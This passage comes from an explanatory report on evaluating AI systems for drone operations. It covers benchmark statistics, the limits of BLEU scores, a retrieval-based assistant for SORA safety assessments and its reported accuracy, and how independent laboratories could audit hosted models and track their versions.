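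The number of questions sets another limit. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

maximum error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A perfect score on all 2,000 questions would therefore rule out only error rates above about 0.15%, or one in 670. Supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous landing in 100,000 would take about 300,000 landings with no dangerous ones. Few operators could do this with real aircraft, so most would have to combine simulation, flight trials and guards whose failure rates are easier to measure.

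Text-similarity scores are even weaker. *Scenario-Driven Evaluation of Autonomous Agents* (Sezgin, 2025) reports a BLEU score of 0.82 for a drone decision system. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. "Descend to 20 metres and hold position" and "descend to 2 metres and hold position" share every word except the number. Sezgin treats the score as proof that the system is effective for operational commands, but BLEU can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a dangerous change to a number.

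Benchmarks remain useful for rejecting weak models with little effort. An integrator could reasonably exclude a model that gets half the questions on airspace rules wrong, then test the remaining candidates on its own images and aircraft.

### A language model that helps with the paperwork

Language models may also help people prepare and review the safety documents. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a research prototype built with support from Switzerland's aviation authority. For each question, software searches a set of EASA texts on SORA and passes the most relevant passages to an open-weight language model, which must cite them in its answer. The model is instructed to say when the passages are insufficient.

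The prototype can also take a short description of a flight and suggest the regulatory route, the initial ground and air risk, and how deep the assessment should be. It is not allowed to approve anything, and qualified assessors and the authority remain responsible for the outcome. The system stores the passages and the full prompt for later review. It keeps any reasoning trace separate and does not treat it as evidence.

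The reported accuracy was 81.8% across the four kinds of suggestion. It was lowest, at 66.6%, for the regulatory route, where a mistake could lead an applicant to prepare the wrong documents. The test covered only five invented operations, and the figures don't match that number, since the accuracy for each kind of suggestion should then be a multiple of 20%.

The test of written answers has a similar problem. When a question used the regulation's own words, the search always found the right passage, but the passages fully supported only half of the answers. The paper describes 15 questions, but its percentages match 12, with four in each group, so "half" would be two answers out of four. The result shows that finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a sound answer, but the sample is too small to estimate how often the assistant fails.

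Assessors should remain responsible because an authority can't pass its legal duty to a program, but this doesn't ensure that they will notice mistakes. Immordino and colleagues recognise this and argue that the software should enforce the boundary, for example by marking borderline classifications as uncertain. They did not test whether assessors made better decisions with the tool. The loan study suggests that assessors might accept well-written errors, so an authority could ask them to classify a flight themselves first and then compare their classification with the tool's.

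### Who could audit a hosted model?

An aviation authority can question the operator and refuse an authorisation, but it may have no practical way to examine a model on a provider's servers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the models through an interface or to their source code. It can use these powers to check compliance with the AI Act or investigate systemic risks, but it is not responsible for approving a particular drone's landing software.

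A testing laboratory hired by the integrator is the most realistic independent auditor today. It can send the model thousands of aerial pictures through the interface the drone uses, and repeat each test to measure random variation. The tests can include covered people, blurred frames and missing images. The laboratory should keep the pictures secret so that nobody can train the model on them. The integrator's contract may need to permit such testing, because some providers restrict it.

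Testing from outside can reveal failures without explaining them. Auditors need the provider's cooperation to examine training data, the model's internal numbers or its procedures for releasing updates. The provider has a fair reason to limit this access, since a leak of its weights could be very damaging. It could let auditors work on its premises, or run their tests itself and return the internal measurements without releasing the weights. The second arrangement requires auditors to trust the provider's software.

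A laboratory that depends on one provider for most of its income may hesitate to publish a bad result. Aviation authorities could make laboratories more independent by accrediting them and assigning them to cases, while industry still pays the fees.

An outside auditor also can't confirm that the hosted weights stay the same after the test. The provider can report a version number with each reply, but the customer has to trust that number. The audit report should therefore name the version, settings and test dates. The drone's runtime guard could then block landings proposed by any other version. This would have prevented the tarpaulin landing if the last audit came before the update and the provider had reported the change.
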